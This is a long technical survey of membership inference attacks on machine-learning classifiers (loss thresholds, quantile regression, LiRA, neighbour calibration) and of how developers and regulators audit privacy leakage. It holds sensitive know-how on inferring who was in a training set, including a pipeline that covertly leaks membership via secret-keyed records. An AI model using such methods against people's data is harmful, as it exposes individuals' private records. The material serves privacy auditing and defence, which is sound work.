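The average-loss attack did almost as well as the more compute-intensive attack on two of the three datasets. But it flagged 44% of non-members as members on CIFAR-10, so it can't identify anyone with confidence there. Because the average loss is its only threshold, the developer can't choose the false positive rate.

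Yeom and colleagues also explain why direct comparison works at all. They measure an attack by its advantage, which is TPR minus FPR. Suppose the loss can never exceed some number B, and an attacker calls each record a non-member with probability loss / B. Then:

- TPR = 1 − (average loss on members) / B
- FPR = 1 − (average loss on non-members) / B
- Advantage = (average loss on non-members − average loss on members) / B

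The advantage is the gap between the two average losses, divided by B. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the advantage equals the gap in accuracy. A model that is right on 99% of its training records and 90% of new ones gives this attacker an advantage of 0.09. Overfitting is therefore enough to cause leakage, and a developer can detect it without any simulation.

Overfitting is not necessary for membership leakage. Yeom and colleagues built a training procedure that adds extra records to the training set, derived from the real ones with a secret key. Anyone with the key can query the finished model on the extra records and learn which records were members. With large enough networks, the attacker's advantage was at least 0.9 on all three datasets, and model accuracy fell by less than five percentage points. The MNIST models were almost equally accurate on training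 data and new data, so comparing ordinary losses would probably have revealed very little. A developer who uses training software from an untrusted supplier can't rule out this kind of leakage by measuring losses.

### A threshold from non-members alone

Ye and colleagues let the assessor choose the FPR. Their population attack runs the reference non-members through the target and picks the loss threshold c that satisfies

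(number of reference non-members with a loss of c or less) / (number of reference non-members) = α,

where α is the FPR the assessor wants. With 10,000 reference non-members and an α of 0.1%, c is the tenth-lowest loss. The attack flags every record with a loss of c or less. It uses no members to set the threshold, and needs them only to measure the TPR afterwards.

Ye and colleagues compared the population attack with a version of the original shadow-model attack on Purchase100, a dataset of shopping records. The shadow-model attack set its thresholds using 999 extra models, while the population attack used 1,000 non-members per class. At an FPR of about 5%, the two attacks gave the same answer on 97% of the training records they tested.

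Each attack found only 6.6% of members at that FPR, though, barely more than the 5% that random guessing would find. Another attack, which used 999 shadow models to set a separate threshold for each record, found 20.4%. The two weak attacks lack calibration, since they apply the same threshold to easy and difficult records.

### A separate threshold for each record

Shadow models are one way to set a threshold for each record, but the reference non-members can also supply one. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression*, train a single extra model that looks at a record and predicts how high a non-member like it would score on the target. The attack has four steps:

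1. Score each reference non-member on the target. The score is the target's raw output for the correct label minus its highest raw output for any other label, so a higher score means more confidence.
2. Train a second model, the quantile model, to predict from a record x the score q(x) that only a share α of comparable non-members would exceed.
3. Score the record under test on the target.
4. Flag the record as a member if its score is at least q(x).

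The quantile model learns to do this by minimising the pinball loss, which penalises errors in the two directions differently. If a non-member's true score is s and the predicted threshold is q, the penalty is

- (1 − α) × (s − q) if s is above q
- α × (q − s) if s is below q

With an α of 1%, the penalty is 0.99 for a threshold that is one point too low and 0.01 for one that is one point too high, so the model learns to set thresholds that few non-members exceed. Suppose a group of similar non-members has the same threshold, and a fraction p of their scores lies above it. Raising the threshold slightly increases the loss in proportion to α for the fraction 1 − p below it, and reduces the loss in proportion to 1 − α for the fraction p above it. These effects cancel when α(1 − p) = (1 − α)p, which means p = α. At the best threshold, the fraction of non-members that score above it, which is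 the FPR, is therefore exactly α.

Bertran and colleagues prove that the overall FPR is exactly α if the quantile model minimises the pinball loss over the whole population and can shift all its thresholds by a constant. If it can also shift the thresholds of a particular group, such as patients over 80, the FPR is α within that group. A single threshold for everyone could produce most of its false positives in one group. A quantile model trained on a finite sample only approximates these guarantees, so Bertran and colleagues measured the FPR on separate records that neither the target nor the quantile model had trained on.

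LiRA compares a record's score on the target model with the same record's scores on other models, while quantile regression compares it with the scores of similar records on the target model. The quantile regression attack therefore needs nothing from the developer's training pipeline. Bertran and colleagues used the same standard image network as their quantile model against every image classifier, whatever the target's architecture.

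They trained each image classifier on half of a dataset and the quantile model on the other half. The table gives each attack's precision at an FPR of 0.1%, followed in brackets by the TPR that this precision implies when members and non-members are equally common.

| Dataset | One threshold for all records | LiRA, 8 shadow models | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60.9% (0.16%) | 93.7% (1.5%) | 64.5% (0.18%) |
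| CIFAR-100 | 65.8% (0.19%) | 99.0% (9.7%) | 85.4% (0.59%) |
| ImageNet | 46.8% (0.09%) | 98.7% (7.8%) | 99.6% (28%) |

On ImageNet, which has more than a million images in 1,000 classes, quantile regression found over three times as many members as LiRA with eight shadow models. It also beat the results Carlini and colleagues published for 64 shadow models. It took 16 hours on GPUs, or 128 hours including the hyperparameter search. The ImageNet result is the best evidence for direct measurement, because ImageNet was the largest of the three tasks and the one where shadow models took the most compute.

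The CIFAR results are much less favourable. On CIFAR-10, quantile regression was barely better than using one threshold for all records, and LiRA found about eight times as many members. Bertran and colleagues suggest that 25,000 non-members were too few for the quantile model to learn from, and add that training shadow models is feasible at that scale anyway. That is a fair answer for a small image classifier, but it doesn't help a developer who has a small set of sensitive records and a model that takes a lot of compute to train.

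Results on tabular data, which is closer to hospital or census records, fall in between. The targets were decision-tree models trained on public datasets of roughly 5,000 to 20,000 records. Quantile regression, which required training one extra model, had higher precision than LiRA with 64 shadow models on four of the eight datasets and lower precision on the other four.

Bertran and colleagues also found that the attack with the lowest pinball loss on non-members was the best on every dataset. LiRA's thresholds had the lower loss on CIFAR, and quantile regression's did on ImageNet. An assessor can therefore choose between attacks using non-members alone and keep every known member for the final measurement.

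Auditors of differential privacy have since adopted the method. They guess which canaries the model trained on and convert the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on epsilon. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (Liu, Boglioni et al., 2025) did this on CIFAR-10 with a single training run per audit. It used a second model, trained on non-members, to predict the mean and standard deviation of each canary's score. This raised the average lower bound on epsilon from 0.208 to 0.253 with 47,500 training records, and from 0.098 to 0.268 with 20,000 training records, all of them canaries.

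The bounds are small. Liu and colleagues followed earlier work in trying many numbers of guesses and keeping the highest bound, so the 95% confidence of each bound doesn't strictly carry over to the highest one. The comparison with the simpler method is still fair because they treated both methods the same way.

### A classifier trained on known members

The methods so far either use members only to measure the result or reduce them to one average. An assessor with many known members can also train a classifier on the target's predictions for some known members and non-members, then test it on others. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (Song and Mittal, 2020) describes this approach, which earlier researchers had used. It is the original attack by Shokri and colleagues, but it needs no shadow models because the labelled examples come from the target itself.

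The classifier can combine many signals and pick up patterns that a threshold on one score would miss. Archbold and colleagues gave theirs the loss, the label, and the activations and gradients from the last ten layers of the target, so they needed white-box access. They assembled 10,000 protest photographs, half from the target's training dataset and half from a separate collection of news images. They trained the classifier on 80% of the photographs and tested it on the rest.

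The test set of 2,000 photographs contained only about 1,000 non-members, too few to measure an FPR of 0.1% precisely. The members and non-members also came from different collections, and a classifier can learn to tell the collections apart without detecting any leakage.

A trained classifier is not always the stronger attack. Song and Mittal re-examined two defences whose designers had reported that attack classifiers could do no better than guess. One trains the target to mislead an attack classifier, and the other adds noise to the target's outputs. Song and Mittal attacked the same models with simple thresholds on measures such as the probability of the correct label.

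| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy of attack classifier, as reported | Accuracy of threshold attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against an attack classifier | Purchase100 | 51.6% | 59.5% |
| Training against an attack classifier | Texas100 | 51.0% | 58.6% |
| Noise on the outputs | Location30 | 50.1% | 69.1% |
| Noise on the outputs | Texas100 | 50.3% | 74.2% |

Song and Mittal attribute part of the failure to poor settings, such as the number of layers or the learning rate, and recommend running simple attacks alongside classifiers. Simple threshold attacks have fewer settings to get wrong. Song and Mittal set their thresholds with shadow models, but a developer could use known records instead. Setting a separate threshold for each class improved every attack they tried, but it takes more data. Spreading 10,000 non-members over 100 classes leaves only 100 per class, which is too few to set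 a threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate.

The methods differ in what they need before scoring begins. Measuring TPR and FPR for any of them also requires members and non-members that were not used in the attack.

| Method | Members needed to set up the attack | Non-members needed to set up the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average-loss threshold | Only their average loss | None |
| Population attack | None | Enough to locate the threshold |
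| Quantile regression | None | Many, to train the quantile model |
| Trained classifier | Many | Many |

### How many records an audit needs

Suppose a developer runs the population attack with 1,000 known members and 20,000 reference non-members. The developer uses half of the non-members to set the threshold. For an FPR of 0.1%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest loss among these 10,000 records. The developer then measures the actual FPR on the other half.

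If 10 of them pass, the FPR is 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05% to 0.18%. Because both halves are random samples, any count from 3 to 20 would be unremarkable. The developer should report the rate on the second half, even if it misses the target.

If 50 of the 1,000 known members pass, the TPR is 5%, with an interval of about 3.7% to 6.5%. Members are about 50 times as likely as non-members to pass. If half the records under test are members, the PPV is 98%. If only 1% are members, the PPV falls to 34%, because false positives from the many non-members outnumber the true positives.

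With only 1,000 non-members, a measured FPR of 0.1% means a single false alarm, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.003% to 0.56%. Zero false alarms would not prove that the FPR is zero, since an attack with a true FPR of 0.3% would produce none about one time in twenty. To measure an FPR of 0.01% as precisely as 0.1% in the first example, the developer would need 100,000 non-members.

The number of known members matters less at these rates, since an attack on a leaky model will flag dozens of them. A shortage of non-members is the more likely obstacle, especially for a developer who has trained on nearly everything available. Quantile regression makes the shortage worse because it uses some of the non-members to train a second model.

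### What direct measurement assumes

The membership labels must be correct. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 scoring non-members were in the training data, perhaps as duplicates. If the attack finds 5% of members, it will flag about five of those 100, and the measured FPR will rise from 0.1% to 0.15%. The model then appears to leak less than it does. Developers with complete records can search for duplicates first. Bertran and colleagues suggest that an attacker without the list can take a random sample of the population and treat it as non-members, if training used only a small fraction of the population. That condition may not hold for a model trained on much of the public web.

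The known members must represent the whole training set. Suppose 2% of members are unusual, and an attack finds half of those but only 1% of the rest. Its overall TPR is about 2%. If a hospital supplies only routine cases for the audit, the measured TPR will be 1%, and the result will leave out the most exposed patients. A random sample from the full training list avoids this, though a sample of 1,000 records would include only about 20 unusual ones.

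The reference non-members must be comparable to the members. Ye and colleagues give the example of a test in which all members are red and all non-members are blue, so an attack could succeed without any information from the model. They warn that mismatched data can also make leakage look smaller than it is. Critics challenge this assumption of comparability more than any other, and random selection before training is the surest way to satisfy it.

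There must be enough reference non-members for the FPR in question, as the example showed, and enough members left over to measure the TPR.

The assessor also needs losses or probabilities, because predicted labels carry far less information. With labels alone, the obvious attack is to flag every correctly classified record as a member. If the model is right on 90% of new records, this attack has an FPR of 90%, and no adjustment can bring it down to 0.1%. Developers can always compute losses on their own models, but an auditor using a public interface may not be able to.

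### What audit tools offer

Several audit tools support parts of this approach. Ye and colleagues released their attacks in Privacy Meter, an open-source audit library, and Google has built Song and Mittal's evaluation methods into its TensorFlow Privacy library. *Privacy Estimation*, a guide to Oracle's audit tool, assumes an attacker who can see prediction probabilities and has a small amount of data with known membership. It acknowledges that this may seem a strong assumption, but argues that an attacker could obtain such data through a side channel. A developer auditing its own model doesn't need that argument because it already has such data.

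AI Sweden, the Swedish national centre for applied AI, develops the LeakPro framework. According to a description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, LeakPro deliberately gives its simulated attackers more side information than real attackers would usually have. Giving them a list of known members fits that policy well, since few outsiders would have one.

Meta's tool leans more towards shadow models. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) describes implementations of LiRA and RMIA, and a lightweight attack that calibrates scores without training further models. It doesn't list the population attack or quantile regression. The tool's project description offers an off-the-shelf analysis that "approximately" assesses leakage from an already trained model, and gives shadow-model attacks as an example of a deeper one. Anyone who wants to measure leakage directly with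 reference non-members has to add the attack, which is possible because the tool keeps attacks separate from the analysis of their scores.

That analysis also converts attack results to a lower bound on epsilon, which is ln(TPR / FPR) if delta is negligible. A TPR of 5% at an FPR of 0.1% gives ln 50, or about 3.9. With the low end of the TPR interval and the high end of the FPR interval from the example with 10,000 scoring non-members, the bound falls to about 3.0. With 1,000 scoring non-members and one false alarm, it falls to about 1.9. The model and the attack are the same in both cases, and the bound is lower in the second only because the developer had fewer non-members. The conversion is meaningful as a test of differential privacy only if the training records were chosen at random, as canaries are.

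PrivacyGuard computes intervals for these figures by resampling the scored records, typically 1,000 times. The intervals can be wide. In a demonstration on CIFAR-10 with three shadow models, the 95% interval for RMIA's epsilon at a TPR of 1% ran from −0.75 to 1.76, which is compatible with no leakage. Melis and colleagues warn that the resampling assumes the canaries' results are independent, and that this assumption fails when one model trains on all the canaries. For that case they supply a separate method designed for audits with a single training run.

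The resampling method also tries a grid of thresholds on the same records and takes the highest upper limit as its final epsilon. This is a cautious choice for a developer who would rather overestimate the leakage, but the resulting epsilon is not a lower bound, and the grid does not include FPRs below 1%. A developer who wants the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% has to set that threshold separately, on non-members not used for scoring.

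## The case for counting only what a black-box outsider can do

A developer who has the membership list can find leakage that nobody else could. Some researchers think a measure of risk should leave this leakage out, because they define privacy risk as what a real attacker can achieve. A real attacker queries a finished model without knowing who was in its training data, and most of the people the attacker might ask about were not in it.

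The fullest evidence for this position comes from Jebreel and colleagues, who object to four habits in published tests of LiRA, the attack that compares a record's score on the target model with its scores on shadow models. Researchers attack overconfident models, set thresholds on the target's own labelled data, test on equal numbers of members and non-members, and rarely check whether a second training run would expose the same records.

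### Rare members and false alarms

The share of members among the records an attacker tests, written π, strongly affects the PPV:

PPV = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The numerator is the share of tested records that are flagged members, and the denominator adds the share that are flagged non-members. The table applies the attack from the earlier audit example, with a TPR of 5% and an FPR of 0.1%, to 100,000 records.

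| Members among the records | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,500 | 50 | 98% |
| 10% | 500 | 90 | 85% |
| 1% | 50 | 99 | 34% |

The attack performs equally well in every row. A flag multiplies the odds of membership by TPR / FPR, which is 50 here. At a membership rate of 1%, the odds start at 1 to 99, so a flag raises them only to 50 to 99. Reaching a PPV of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, would require a TPR / FPR of 19 × 99 = 1,881. With a TPR of 5%, the attacker would need an FPR below about 0.0027%, or one false alarm in roughly 38,000 non-members.

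Jebreel and colleagues regard membership rates of 10% or less as realistic, because a training set is usually a small part of a larger population, especially in sensitive fields. At a PPV of 34%, about two out of three flagged people were never in the data, so anyone flagged can plausibly deny having been in it. They don't consider such a result harmless, because it can still point an attacker to people worth investigating. In the example, being flagged raises the probability that a person was in the data from 1% to 34%.

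The right value of π also depends on what the attacker already knows. It is very low for a stranger who tests names from a phone book, but may be one half or higher for a colleague who knows that someone attended a particular clinic in the years when it collected its data.

### LiRA against models that generalise well

Jebreel and colleagues assumed a strong attacker, which can only query the target but can train 256 shadow models on data from the same source, with roughly the right architecture and settings. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, about 52,000 photographs of German traffic signs, and about 197,000 shopping records from Purchase-100. For each training recipe, they trained 256 models on random halves of the data, and each model served once as the target while the others served as shadow models.

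The baseline recipe was the one Carlini and colleagues had used. A second added standard measures against overfitting, such as more distortion of the training images, a stronger penalty on large weights, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. A third also used transfer learning, starting from a network already trained on ImageNet and adapting it in a few passes over the new data.

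The table gives results for online LiRA, along with the loss ratio, which is the average loss on test data divided by the average loss on training data. A ratio of 1 means the model is as confident on new records as on its training records.

| Dataset | Recipe | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Baseline | 93.6% | 71.0 | 10.27% |
| CIFAR-10 | Anti-overfitting | 94.1% | 1.88 | 2.72% |
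| CIFAR-10 | With transfer learning | 97.0% | 1.36 | 0.52% |
| CIFAR-100 | Baseline | 69.3% | 10.16 | 15.79% |
| CIFAR-100 | Anti-overfitting | 68.2% | 1.50 | 3.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | With transfer learning | 83.6% | 1.84 | 2.37% |
| Traffic signs | Baseline | 98.7% | 1.37 | 0.27% |
| Traffic signs | With transfer learning | 98.9% | 1.01 | 0.11% |
| Purchase-100 | Baseline | 94.9% | 1.70 | 4.49% |
| Purchase-100 | Anti-overfitting | 93.2% | 1.22 | 0.83% |

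Leakage fell steeply with little loss of accuracy, and transfer learning improved accuracy wherever the team applied it. Developers would want most of these measures anyway, so the added privacy requires little sacrifice. On CIFAR-10, an attack with a single threshold for all records found about 0.1% of members under every recipe, the same as random guessing would at that false positive rate.

The 20-fold fall on CIFAR-10 somewhat overstates the protection. The version of LiRA that shares one variance among all records held up better once the models generalised. It found 3.48% of members under the anti-overfitting recipe and 0.83% with transfer learning, so the share found by the best available attack fell about 12-fold. An outsider who trains only OUT models in advance did worse. Even with a shared variance, offline LiRA found 1.48% and 0.25% of members in the same two settings.

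Jebreel and colleagues argue that membership matters most in fields such as medicine, which also need accurate and well-regularised models, so the models that leak most are the least suitable for use there. But they acknowledge that scarce or unbalanced data can bring the loss gap back, and a hospital with a few thousand patients may have that problem. Their experiments covered only small and medium-sized classifiers and two attacks, LiRA and the single threshold.

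### Thresholds that an outsider could set

The TPRs in the table come from thresholds set on each target's own scores, using known membership labels. To imitate an outsider, Jebreel and colleagues instead found the threshold that gave the intended FPR on each of the other 255 models and applied the median of those thresholds to the target. The next table shows the resulting PPV of online LiRA on CIFAR-10, averaged over all 256 targets.

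| Recipe | Intended FPR | PPV, 10% members | PPV, 1% members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.001% | 99% | 95% |
| Anti-overfitting | 0.001% | 91% | 67% |
| With transfer learning | 0.001% | 71% | 49% |
| Baseline | 0.1% | 92% | 51% |
| Anti-overfitting | 0.1% | 73% | 22% |
| With transfer learning | 0.1% | 37% | 5% |

At an intended FPR of 0.001%, thresholds set on the target itself gave a PPV of 100% in every case. This is almost guaranteed, because each model had about 25,000 non-members and 0.001% of them is a quarter of a record, so the threshold has to sit above every non-member in the test. Shadow models can't place the threshold that exactly. Under the anti-overfitting recipe, their thresholds gave an actual FPR that averaged 0.033%, over thirty times the intended rate, and varied greatly from one target to the next.

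The 67% is therefore an average over very different cases, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. Every flag is correct on a target with no false alarms, but with a single false alarm and the average TPR of 0.22%, the PPV at a 1% membership rate drops to about 36%. An outsider who attacks one model doesn't know whether its flags include false alarms. LiRA with a shared variance again did better, with a TPR of 0.64% and a PPV of 80%.

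At an FPR of 0.1%, though, the source of the threshold made almost no difference. On the baseline models, the PPV at a 1% membership rate was 51% either way. On the anti-overfitting models, the formula gives a PPV of 22% for the TPR of 2.72% from target-set thresholds, the same as the outsider's. The low PPVs at this FPR come from the rarity of members and the weaker signal, and hardly at all from the outsider not knowing the target's scores.

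### Do the same records turn up again?

Jebreel and colleagues also repeated the whole CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times with different random seeds. In each run they listed the images that LiRA flagged as members, at an FPR of 0.001%, in at least one of the 128 models trained on them. The lists from two runs shared about half of the images that appeared on either. Across all 12 runs, 4,833 images appeared on at least one list and only 367 on every list, an overlap of 7.6%. At an FPR of 0.1% the overlap was 15.2%. Including runs with other architectures and settings lowered the overlap further.

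Hayes and colleagues found similar instability in language models. A developer who wants to remove or protect the most exposed records can't rely on one run to find them, and an outsider who trains new shadow models may flag different people as members.

Rankings were steadier across runs. The team ranked images by the gap between their scores in models that had trained on them and models that had not, and the rankings from different runs had an average correlation of 0.83. About 330 of the top 500 images in one run were also in another run's top 500, and 134 were in the top 500 in all 12 runs. Most images that dropped out ranked only slightly lower. The team therefore recommends LiRA for ranking records by vulnerability, but not for picking out a small, exact set.

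This evidence has limited bearing on a model already in use. People query one particular model, and if it exposes someone's record, that record is still exposed even though a retrained model might have exposed a different one. The team also says that the instability limits conclusions about individual records but does not show that a deployed model is safe.

### The loss ratio as a cheap warning

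Across 41 model configurations, Jebreel and colleagues found that models with a higher ratio of test loss to training loss leaked more to online LiRA, with a rank correlation of 0.78. Models with ratios below 2 were much less vulnerable. The gap between training and test accuracy was a poorer guide. The baseline CIFAR-10 models had an unremarkable accuracy gap, with 99.9% on training data and 93.6% on test data, but their loss was 71 times higher on test data.

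They propose the ratio as a way to monitor risk without running an attack. It's useful for that, but a ratio below 2 doesn't guarantee that a model is safe. The Purchase-100 baseline had a ratio of 1.70 and a TPR of 4.49%, while the anti-overfitting model on CIFAR-10 had a higher ratio but a lower TPR of 2.72%. Because the ratio is an average, it also can't reveal a few badly exposed records among thousands of safe ones. A very low ratio can mean the model has learned little, so they advise reading it alongside the test loss and accuracy.

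The ratio requires the average loss on members and on comparable non-members, the same inputs as a direct measurement without shadow models. It takes the least computation of the tools to come out of the case for counting only black-box outsiders, but it is a tool for insiders. A developer who can calculate it can also run the population attack with almost no extra computation.

### Five conditions for a real threat

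The broader argument is in Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*. All three also worked on the LiRA study, so the review isn't independent support for it. They hold that a membership inference attack on a classifier threatens privacy only if it meets five conditions at once:

- **Sensitive disclosure (C0).** Membership must reveal something new and confidential. For a certain conclusion about a person's attributes, the training data must cover the whole population, no two records may match what the attacker knows but differ in the confidential value, and the attacker's prior knowledge must be plausible.
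- **No overfitting (C1).** The target's accuracy on training data must be at most 10 percentage points above its accuracy on test data.
- **Competitive accuracy (C2).** The target's test accuracy must be within 5% of the best published result, since nobody would deploy a much worse model.
- **Reliable results (C3).** The attack must find some members at an FPR near zero, with a PPV of at least 95% when 10% of the records are members.
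- **Feasible cost (C4).** The attack must not need computing on the scale of training the target. Two or more extra models count as a high cost.

The paper then applied the conditions to 13 influential attacks, which gave 61 pairs of attack and dataset. Many attack papers did not report enough to check every condition. Of the 37 pairs with known accuracy gaps, 10 met C1, and of the 50 with known test accuracy, 12 met C2. Sixteen of the 61 met C3, including LiRA on three image datasets. Eight of the 13 attacks required a lot of resources. No attack met all of C1 to C4. In one of the two pairs that came closest, the attack targeted a classifier of handwritten digits, needed 50 extra models and identified a single member.

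Jebreel and colleagues add an argument, which they call the membership paradox, that would hold for any attack. If the training data covers only part of a population, someone else may share the attributes that the attacker knows, so the target can deny being the person in the data. If the data covers everyone, membership is already known. They conclude that developers should not give up accuracy for general defences such as differential privacy unless the training data meets the conditions for disclosure, and that regulators might relax their rules.

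The paradox is weakest in the standard medical example, where membership reveals the diagnosis even though the collection omits most people and many patients. The paper itself lists this case as a possible privacy violation. Its remaining defence is that another person's record might match, but an attacker in the membership game already has the complete record, and a detailed clinical record is unlikely to fit two people.

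The cut-offs also matter. The baseline CIFAR-10 models had an accuracy gap of 6 points, so they would pass C1, yet LiRA identified a tenth of their members at an FPR of 0.1%. C4 measures the attacker's effort relative to the effort of training the target, so it treats a small classifier the same as a giant one. Training 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10 took about 29 hours, a short time for anyone with a reason to attack. The survey is convincing evidence that published success rates come mostly from models nobody would deploy, but weaker evidence that a particular deployed model is safe, because most of the papers didn't include such models.

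### What regulators count as a likely attack

What an attacker could realistically do also matters in European law. Data protection rules don't apply to anonymous information, and a recital of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes anonymity depend on the "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) applies this test to AI models, after the Irish regulator asked when a model trained on personal data is anonymous.

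The EDPB declined to treat all such models as anonymous and left the decision to case-by-case assessment. A model qualifies as anonymous only if, for any person in the training data, the chance of extracting their personal data directly from the model or obtaining it through queries is insignificant. National regulators should judge which means an attacker is likely to use by objective factors, such as the nature of the training data, the conditions of release, the time and money an attacker would need, and the available technology. The board lists membership inference among the attacks a developer might test against.

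Parts of the legal test support counting only what a black-box outsider can do. The test takes cost into account, and a regulator may accept lighter testing for a model that only employees can use than for one open to an unknown number of people. But the EDPB also tells regulators to consider unintended third parties and direct access to the model, even where the developer has restricted its outputs. Testing the model only through queries would not meet that requirement.

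The EDPB returned to the question in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026), which update its predecessor's 2014 opinion. The public consultation was due to run until 30 October, according to *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) on the law blog Inside Privacy. The draft covers anonymisation in general and keeps the "reasonably likely" test. The chance of identification need not be zero, and an attack counts only if its answers are precise and reliable enough to single a person out. This condition strongly supports those who stress PPV.

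The EDPB is less accommodating about the attacker's resources. It considers what several parties could do together. In its example, a business partner can't carry out a re-identification technique but could easily hire someone who can, so the technique counts. The same reasoning would apply to an outsider who can't train shadow models but can pay for them. Its possible attackers include rogue employees, cybercriminals and intelligence agencies, though not all are relevant in every case. Developers should be wary of arguing that nobody has a motive, because motives are hard to prove and can change. They should also reassess the risk periodically, because it tends to grow as techniques improve.

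Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published its guidance on 28 March 2025, according to the law firm RPC's *ICO publishes new guidance on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* applies the same legal test and lets organisations ignore a "purely hypothetical or theoretical chance" of identification. It suggests starting with a "motivated intruder" test, which asks whether a determined person with access to resources could identify individuals, according to SCL's *ICO publishes anonymisation guidance*. The ICO also wants organisations to consider hacking and rogue employees. It placed the guidance under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, so the details may change.

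Neither regulator sets a number for TPR, FPR or PPV. Both exclude far-fetched attackers, which is consistent with counting only black-box outsiders, but the attackers they include can be insiders, combine resources and use better methods later.

### The auditor's reply

Auditors can accept much of the evidence from Jebreel and colleagues and still use the membership list. They measured the fall in TPR on CIFAR-10 from 10.27% to 2.72% and 0.52% with thresholds set on the target using known membership labels, as an auditor would. An audit of this kind therefore gives a low figure when the developer has trained the model well and a high one when the developer hasn't.

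Jebreel and colleagues describe target-set thresholds as an upper bound on attack performance from the auditor's perspective. This bound covers only LiRA, but an auditor still wants it because a developer can't undo a release. At an FPR of 0.1%, an outsider with shadow models did about as well as an auditor using target-set thresholds.

An outsider may also be able to set a threshold on the target itself. Jebreel and colleagues bar their attacker from using the target's scores on its training data, but setting a threshold for a chosen FPR requires only the scores of non-members. Records created after training ended are certain to be non-members, although they may differ from the training data in other ways. As Bertran and colleagues suggested, a random sample of the population also works when members are rare. The few members in the sample make the threshold a little too strict, so the attacker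 misses some members but raises fewer false alarms.

Some outsiders will also learn who some of the members are. A rogue employee may copy part of the membership list, a breach may expose it, or people may mention that they took part in a study. With a hundred known members, an attacker could estimate the TPR, then combine it with the FPR and a guess at π to estimate how likely a flagged record is to be a member. If an audit assumes that no outsider will learn any membership labels, its result depends on the developer's security as well as on the model.

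Rare membership remains the strongest part of the outsider's case. An auditor can account for it without changing the attack by reporting the PPV at several membership rates next to the TPR and FPR. For the CIFAR-10 models with transfer learning, a TPR of 0.52% among 25,000 members amounts to 130 records. An outsider testing a population in which 1% are members would flag these along with about 2,500 non-members and could not tell them apart. But an outsider who starts from even odds about each person would be right in more than four out of five accusations. If the records belonged to patients, the European standard of insignificant risk for "any data subject" would matter most to these 130.

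## How much leakage is missed without shadow models

The simplest direct measurement, an attack with one threshold for all records, would not have found those 130 exposed records. Jebreel and colleagues found that it did no better than random guessing on the same CIFAR-10 models. A developer who relied on this attack alone would conclude that the model leaks nothing.

LiRA uses shadow models to estimate how each record would have scored if the target had not trained on it, and the attack has no such estimate. Researchers have looked for ways to get one with less compute. Some use the target's behaviour on similar records, or its internal values, to pick out individual members. Others predict only how many members LiRA would find, without identifying them. Both groups measure their results against LiRA, so the leakage they report missing is what LiRA finds and their method does not. Comparing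 against a stronger attack would increase that amount.

### Similar records in place of shadow models

LiRA trains OUT models only to learn how a record scores on models that never saw it. Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, argue that the target can supply nearly the same information if the assessor queries it on similar records, which they call neighbours. They keep the offline LiRA test and change only where its comparison scores come from:

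- Offline LiRA scores the record x on n models that did not train on it: s(F₁, x), s(F₂, x), …, s(Fₙ, x).
- The neighbour attack scores n similar records on the target F: s(F, x₁), s(F, x₂), …, s(F, xₙ).

The assessor uses the mean and variance of the neighbours' scores in place of μ_out and σ²_out. As in LiRA, the assessor then finds how far into the upper tail of the resulting normal distribution the target's score on x falls. The basic attack requires querying the target but no training.

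The attack assumes that the target's score changes gradually between similar records, so that its score on a nearby non-member is close to the score an OUT model would give x. Rita and colleagues call this assumption local smoothness. Quantile regression depends on a similar regularity, but it has to train a second model to learn it. Liu and colleagues trained theirs on 10,000 or 20,000 held-out images.

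Neighbours that are too similar to a member can make its leakage hard to detect. Suppose the target gives a member a score of 5, and models that did not train on it would give it about 2, with a standard deviation of 1. Good neighbours also score about 2, so the member is three standard deviations above them, which is strong evidence of membership. But the target memorised this member, which also raises the scores of near-copies. If the neighbours are near-copies that average 4.5, the member is only half a standard deviation above them. About 31% of non-members would score at least that far above their neighbours, so the comparison gives little evidence of membership, although the model leaks as much as before.

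A neighbour can also be too far away. A clear photograph of a ship might score 5 on any competent model. If its neighbours are blurred ships that average 2, the photograph looks like a member even when it isn't one. The best distance varies between records. A record that the model barely memorises can have close neighbours, because its score is much the same whether or not the model trained on it, but one that the model memorises easily needs more distant neighbours. Rita and colleagues found no rule for choosing the distance in advance and describe this as the main open problem.

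They tried two sources of neighbours. The test-set neighbours, which are reference non-members in the sense used here, were the held-out test images of the same class most similar to the record. They measured similarity with CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images into lists of numbers that can be compared. They made the synthetic neighbours with the image generator Stable Diffusion, which partly covers the original picture with noise and then redraws it. A strength setting controls how far the new picture may stray from the original. In one example, neighbours made at a strength of 0.45 scored like members, and those made at 0.75 came closer to the scores of OUT models.

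The distance between a record and its neighbours matters less if the neighbours are scored on an early checkpoint of the target. By then the model has learned the general patterns but has not yet memorised individual records, so even close neighbours score like non-members. Rita and colleagues ran the neighbours through the early checkpoint and the record under test through the finished model. A developer can easily save checkpoints, but an outsider rarely has them.

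### What neighbours recover

Rita and colleagues tested the attack on 500 randomly chosen training records that they had deliberately mislabelled. A wrong label makes a record easier to memorise, because nothing else in the data supports that label. For each experiment they trained 64 models, and each of the 500 records was in the training data of half of them. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of CINIC-10.

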